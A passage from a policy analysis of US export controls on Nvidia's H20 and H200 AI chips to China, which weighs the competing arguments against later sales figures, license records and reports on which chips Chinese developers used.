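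The newest estimates of total computing power still favor the controls' defenders:

- The Institute for Progress, as Feith reported in June 2026, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is between 0.9 and 2.3 percent.
- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a September analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, or 4 percent. They thought Huawei would improve substantially by 2030 but was unlikely to catch up.
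- Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data center has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

The two sets of figures are consistent. Each 910C is equivalent to a fifth of a B300, so 600,000 of them are equivalent to about 120,000 B300s, well inside the Institute's range. Huawei can double its output and lead the Chinese market while producing a few percent of what Nvidia produces.

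That growth is harder to attribute to American restrictions. By 2026 Washington had approved sales of both the H20 and the more powerful H200, but Beijing was discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese government told companies to reserve Nvidia's chips for their operations abroad. Huawei's customers were therefore responding at least partly to their own government.

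H20 sales can take revenue from Huawei only if Huawei could have supplied those buyers instead. Peddie reported that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't meet demand. A company that sells everything it makes loses little revenue to a competitor, except perhaps through lower prices. Lutnick's and Sacks's argument would be stronger in a few years, if Huawei ever has unsold chips.

### Leicht's argument from restraint

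The administration may have had a better case than any it made in public. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Anton Leicht tried to reconstruct that case from assumptions he thought officials held.

As Leicht reads the export controls, the United States had tried since 2022 to stop China from developing frontier models but not from using AI throughout its economy. He quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in Beijing in 2024 that Washington wasn't focused on "containing or holding back China". Leicht says the H20 fits this distinction because a country that can buy only H20s can run and improve models but can't build a competitive frontier model from scratch.

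The history only partly supports Leicht. BIS did leave memory bandwidth out of its 2023 limits, which made the H20 possible. But companies also use the A100 and H100 for inference, so the government had been restricting China's inference capacity since 2022, whether it meant to or not. McGuire describes the original aim as hindering China's ability to "develop or run" AI models at scale, a broader aim than Leicht has in mind.

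Leicht also argues that if Washington cut off inference chips, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that it was now targeting their economy. The Chinese government plans to use AI in every industry, which requires a lot of inference but few training chips. Officials might expect Washington to restrict next simpler chips for factories, access to American models, or electrical equipment.

They would then want to respond, but they couldn't do so by trying harder at AI, because they are already doing what they can. Leicht mentions sabotage of American projects, a state-run AI program that the United States would feel compelled to match, new limits on rare materials or older kinds of chips, and faster plans for Taiwan. He admits he doesn't know which of these would happen, and this is the most speculative part of the argument. China did restrict rare earths in April 2025, but in retaliation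 for tariffs, and the H20 restriction ended too soon to show how Beijing would respond to a permanent one.

Finally, Leicht says a country that is winning should avoid shocks. The United States leads in models and chips, and the competition is still mostly commercial, with little of the secrecy and military control that many analysts had feared. He also thinks Chinese production will eventually meet Chinese demand whatever Washington does, so the H20 matters for only a few years. Until then, Chinese companies that run their models on Nvidia's chips delay adapting their software to Huawei's. But if America leads because it has more computing power, as McGuire believes, selling computing power to China shrinks that lead. Leicht acknowledges this and replies only that parts of the administration were more optimistic.

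Leicht considers two ways to restrict the H20 without appearing to attack China's economy. One is to limit China's total computing power, because H20s used for inference free other chips, including smuggled ones, for training. He objects that both governments see computing power as the basis of future growth, so Beijing would see a cap on it as a cap on growth. He may be right about Beijing's reaction, but H20s would still free up chips for training.

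The other option is to rent computing power to China. Heim favored this arrangement, in which Chinese companies would connect to data centers in the United States or the Gulf, American companies would earn the money, and Washington could cut off a customer linked to the military. Leicht likes the idea but doubts that it would reassure Beijing, since no government wants its economy to run on data centers that another country can switch off. Supporters of export controls are also divided over renting. Feith regards it as a loophole that gives China most of the strategic benefit of the chips, and has urged Congress to close it.

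Leicht is most troubled by an objection to selling the H20 that comes from the administration's own goals. The administration wanted the world to build on American AI, and China can compete for that business only with chips it makes itself. Huawei's chips will stay in China as long as Chinese companies are short of computing power, so every H20 sold there could free a comparable Huawei chip for export.

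Events a year later fit this objection well. In September 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A large supply of H20s would have eased that shortage, though probably not chip for chip, since many buyers would have used both.

Leicht doesn't endorse the conclusion. He writes that he is "not quite sure" that exporting the H20 is a good idea, and that he wanted to give both sides something better to argue about than Nvidia's lobbying.

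### Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had proposed a much bigger opening to China before the H20 dispute began. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, he worried about a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war would probably destroy TSMC's factories, so China has a strong reason not to attack as long as it needs their chips. Thompson argued that each American restriction since 2018 had weakened that reason by pushing China to manage without TSMC, while the American AI industry had come to depend on TSMC completely.

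Thompson also warned that China would do better to act early than to wait if AI seemed likely to give the United States a decisive military advantage and China couldn't get the chips to keep up. It wouldn't have to invade, he wrote in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026, because missiles could destroy TSMC's factories.

He therefore wanted to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make Huawei's chips. He also wanted to tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese manufacturers would fall further behind and China would rely on Taiwan again. He conceded that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", and called some of his own proposals dangerous.

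On ChinaTalk, Schneider argued that Thompson had greatly overrated how much chips would matter to a Chinese leader deciding on war. He said the leader would think first about politics at home, the reliability of the army, and whether the United States and Japan would fight, and that AI chips might be "about the 12th thing". If AI gave American and Taiwanese forces a clear advantage, he added, Beijing might decide not to attack because it couldn't win. Thompson had complained that his opponents treated China as a prop in an American story. Schneider replied that Thompson did the same by assuming that China would have no choice but to invade if it were denied chips, when Chinese companies had often worked around such limits.

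Miller and Heim raised the more practical objection that the dependence Thompson wanted to preserve is largely intact without the H20. Most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and computers, and most Chinese companies can still order these from TSMC. Heim accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

Selling the H20 would also be a poor way to increase China's dependence on Taiwan. A delivered chip works for years without further help from Taiwan, and further deliveries need Washington's permission as well as TSMC's factories. Chinese buyers learned in April 2025 how quickly Washington could withdraw that permission.

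*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) also raises Thompson's second danger, arguing that China could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI by taking Taiwan. But the island is a tempting target because American companies depend on TSMC, and selling China a million H20s would not change that.

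## The main disagreements tested against later events

Lutnick's Commerce Department allowed the sales. It granted H20 licenses in August 2025, and Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. The arrangement was still informal on August 27, when Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government hadn't published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025).

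Chinese officials also had objections to the H20. On July 31, three days after the letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained a "back door". It cited proposals in Congress to make chipmakers build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials kept urging companies to buy domestic chips.

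Kress thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion in H20s to China in the quarter to October 2025 if the "geopolitical" problems eased. The problems did not ease, and Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, and the government's 15 percent would be $9 million.

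Nvidia sold far more H20s outside China, about $650 million worth in the quarter to July 2025, according to AlphaStreet's record of the August earnings call. That is roughly 54,000 chips at the same price, although Huang had said in May that nobody else could use this stock. The letter's argument about scarce supply was therefore a little stronger than it looked in July, though most of the stock was still unsold.

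### From the H20 to the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the U.S. government. In mid-January 2026, BIS issued a matching rule. For chips below two limits, it would now review export license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

| | H20 | H200 | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
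| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | below 6.5 TB/s |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | none |

The rule came with conditions, some of which address objections in the July letter. Nvidia has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and it can't send China more than half the volume it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The buyer has to screen customers who use them remotely.

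The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made the 15 percent charge on H20s legally doubtful. H200s enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect its 25 percent charge as an import tariff.

Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026. The table shows its sales to China of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20, H100 and H200.

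| Period | Nvidia's Hopper sales to China |
|---|---|
| Quarter to April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20) |
| Quarter to July 27, 2025 | none |
| Two quarters to January 25, 2026 | about $60 million (H20) |
| Quarter to April 26, 2026 | none |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | less than $890 million |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The July 2026 figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia disclosed only that the shipments made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data center revenue. Even the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the following quarter.

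On November 17, 2026, Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's departure, told analysts that Nvidia's forecast included no more licensed Hopper sales to China, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. At the start of December 2026, American policy allowed sales to China of a much better chip than the H20, but Nvidia wasn't shipping either one there.

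### Did the reversal lead to wider access?

The signatories warned that giving way on the H20 would embolden China and others to ask for more. A little over four months later, Washington approved the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing speed. Unlike the H20, the H200 is good at training as well as inference, so the approval abandoned the distinction officials had used to call the H20 harmless.

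The first decision probably made the second easier. The H200 deal kept the government's share but raised it from 15 to 25 percent, and it reused the argument that a chip is safe to sell if Americans have something better. Trump was already considering sales beyond the H20 when he confirmed the 15 percent deal on August 11, saying he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Kress told analysts that month that Nvidia was also asking to sell Blackwell in China.

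But the letter described a different sequence, in which China would take the H20s and then come back for more. Instead, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, and Washington then offered a better chip. If Chinese companies had bought a million H20s in the fall of 2025, Nvidia would have had a weaker case for a new product and the administration less reason to approve one. Even if Beijing's refusal is read as a way of asking for a better chip, that mechanism differs from the one the signatories described.

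Other factors would have favored approving H200 sales even if Lutnick had done what the letter asked. Huang had regular access to Trump, Huawei was improving its chips, and Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce at the end of October. The H20 decision probably made the H200 approval easier, but no public evidence shows that the approval depended on it.

China's access to advanced chips hasn't widened steadily since, either. Washington still barred direct exports of Blackwell chips to China in July 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on Chinese use of advanced chips rented through data centers in third countries. The announcement includes the unusual remark that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

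According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China. They also need one to supply them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule closes much of the loophole David Feith had complained about and restricts the arrangement Lennart Heim had preferred to selling chips.

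So the signatories were right that the H20 would not be the last concession. They would have been wrong to expect concessions only.

### Did China become dependent?

Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology depended on Beijing letting them buy it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting and that regulators discouraged H20 purchases partly in response. The insult may explain the timing of the restrictions, but it can't explain why they outlasted the H20.

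One explanation is that Beijing turned down the H20 to bargain for a better chip, or for relief from the American ban on high-bandwidth memory. The approval of the H200, a better chip, fits this account well because it came within months of the refusal. But a government that was only bargaining would have been expected to accept the H200.

China mostly didn't accept the H200. Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales and that it couldn't sell all the chips it had licenses for. It took a $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s and related orders in the first half of its fiscal year. Beijing could still have been waiting for the better Blackwell chips, but eight months is a long time to leave its AI companies short of computing power.

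The other explanation is self-sufficiency. David Sacks, who had argued that selling chips to China would take business from Huawei, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting them because it wanted semiconductor independence. Beijing's terms for finally admitting H200s support his explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported on August 21 that the authorities were deciding on imports one by one. Companies had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each, but they had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

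Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also reports that the chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. The rule is hard to explain as a bargaining position, but it makes sense if the Chinese government wants its leading AI companies to have some Nvidia chips while it saves the mainland market for Chinese manufacturers.

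Those manufacturers benefited because Nvidia had no Hopper sales in China in the quarter to April 2026 and few in the next. This left the market for new AI chips, whether legally imported or made in China, largely to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers. Eric Xu's statement that Huawei's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China is easy to believe for this period. But those sales are weaker evidence of which chips developers would choose, because the Chinese government was making much of the choice for them.

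Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China in about six months, although applications are easy to file and may overstate what buyers will pay for. But Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the 25 percent tariff on to its customers, which suggests they could do without its chips, since a supplier can usually raise the price of a product its customers need.

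Lutnick's theory was never properly tested, because 5,000 H20s were too few to make China dependent on them. But its underlying assumption, that the Chinese government would choose better chips now over its own industry later, proved wrong. The Brookings argument had a similar problem, because Beijing kept up the incentive to build Chinese chips by limiting the sales itself.

### Did companies linked to the military get chips?

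On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export license records that the government normally keeps confidential. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, so they concern the H200 and comparable chips after the December approval, not the H20 licenses of August 2025. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter.

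Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total.

Some of the buyers were added to the list of Chinese military companies only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. But the largest disclosed sale that BIS approved to a company on the list was to Tencent, which another part of the US government had added in January 2025, before the approval.

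The Pentagon's label covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion as well as companies the army controls. It mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and doesn't forbid exports. Tencent called its listing a mistake. The records show that Washington was willing to supply companies it officially connects with the Chinese military, which is a serious point in the signatories' favor. But the signatories predicted that the army would use the chips, and the records don't show that it did.

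The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The word "possible" leaves open whether these intermediaries were smuggling fronts, but the allegation casts doubt on Nvidia's assurance in July 2025 that the government had full visibility of every H20 transaction, because a government that misjudges an intermediary can't see where the chips go next.

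EconoTimes, in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026), notes that the entries in those records are marked "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, 2026, Kessler of BIS told Mast's committee that "very few" chips had shipped and called the number "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance.

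Kessler's description was fair in July but out of date by October. If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, the $2.4 billion in sales between late July and late October comes to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. That is around a tenth of the approved number, which includes AMD's chips.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of an H200's processing speed. If all 879,868 chips had shipped and all had been H200s, they would have matched the processing speed of nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, more than twice the 600,000 that Huawei planned to make in 2026. The quarter's actual sales were equivalent to 130,000 to 160,000 910Cs, or about a quarter of Huawei's plan. Nvidia called the licensed quantities "small amounts", which is hard to defend except by comparison with its sales everywhere else.

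Chinese officials did more than American officials to keep these chips out of China. The licensing system described in Mast's records would have allowed several times as much computing power into China as the H20 sale the signatories opposed.

### Did H20s power China's next models?

The H20 sales that the letter tried to stop can't have helped Chinese developers much. Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024 and sold about 380,000 more, worth $4.6 billion, just before the April 2025 restriction. The sales after the July reversal came to about 5,000 chips, less than half a percent of that total. If H20s helped Chinese developers in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of those chips had arrived before the letter was sent.

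Whether the older ones helped is a better question, and the companies' own papers mostly name a different chip. In the account of R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it did the reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. Training an experimental version took about 198 hours and R1 itself about 80. With 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data, the total is:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

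Training R1 on H800s cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding the base model, which cost far more. In March 2025, DeepSeek had written that it also ran its public service on H800s. If DeepSeek's account of the chips it used is complete, John Moolenaar was wrong that H20s "directly enabled" R1.

Other companies described similar equipment. Moonshot AI said it trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on H800s. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model. But in January 2025 MiniMax had also reported tuning an earlier model's inference for the H20 and using more than 75 percent of the chip's processing speed. This fits the H20's design and is direct evidence that a leading Chinese developer ran models on the chip.

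From mid-2025 the evidence comes increasingly from anonymous sources, and it points in several directions:

- **Domestic chips.** The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference. In January 2026, Zhipu said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. It is a much smaller undertaking than a frontier language model.
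- **Smuggled chips.** The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for this. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, without explaining how the government knew.
- **Rented chips.** Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report from November 2025. This was generally legal until the rule of November 2026.

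None of these reports describes the H20 as a main training chip, but they don't rule out its heavy use in related work. Technical papers usually name the chips used for the final training run but give few details about failed experiments, synthetic data or the servers that answer users' questions. Those are the uses for which the signatories thought the H20 was dangerous. The H20 can also contribute to training indirectly. A company could serve its customers on H20s, train on the H800s this frees up and rent Blackwells in Malaysia for its experiments, and its paper would still mention only the H800s.
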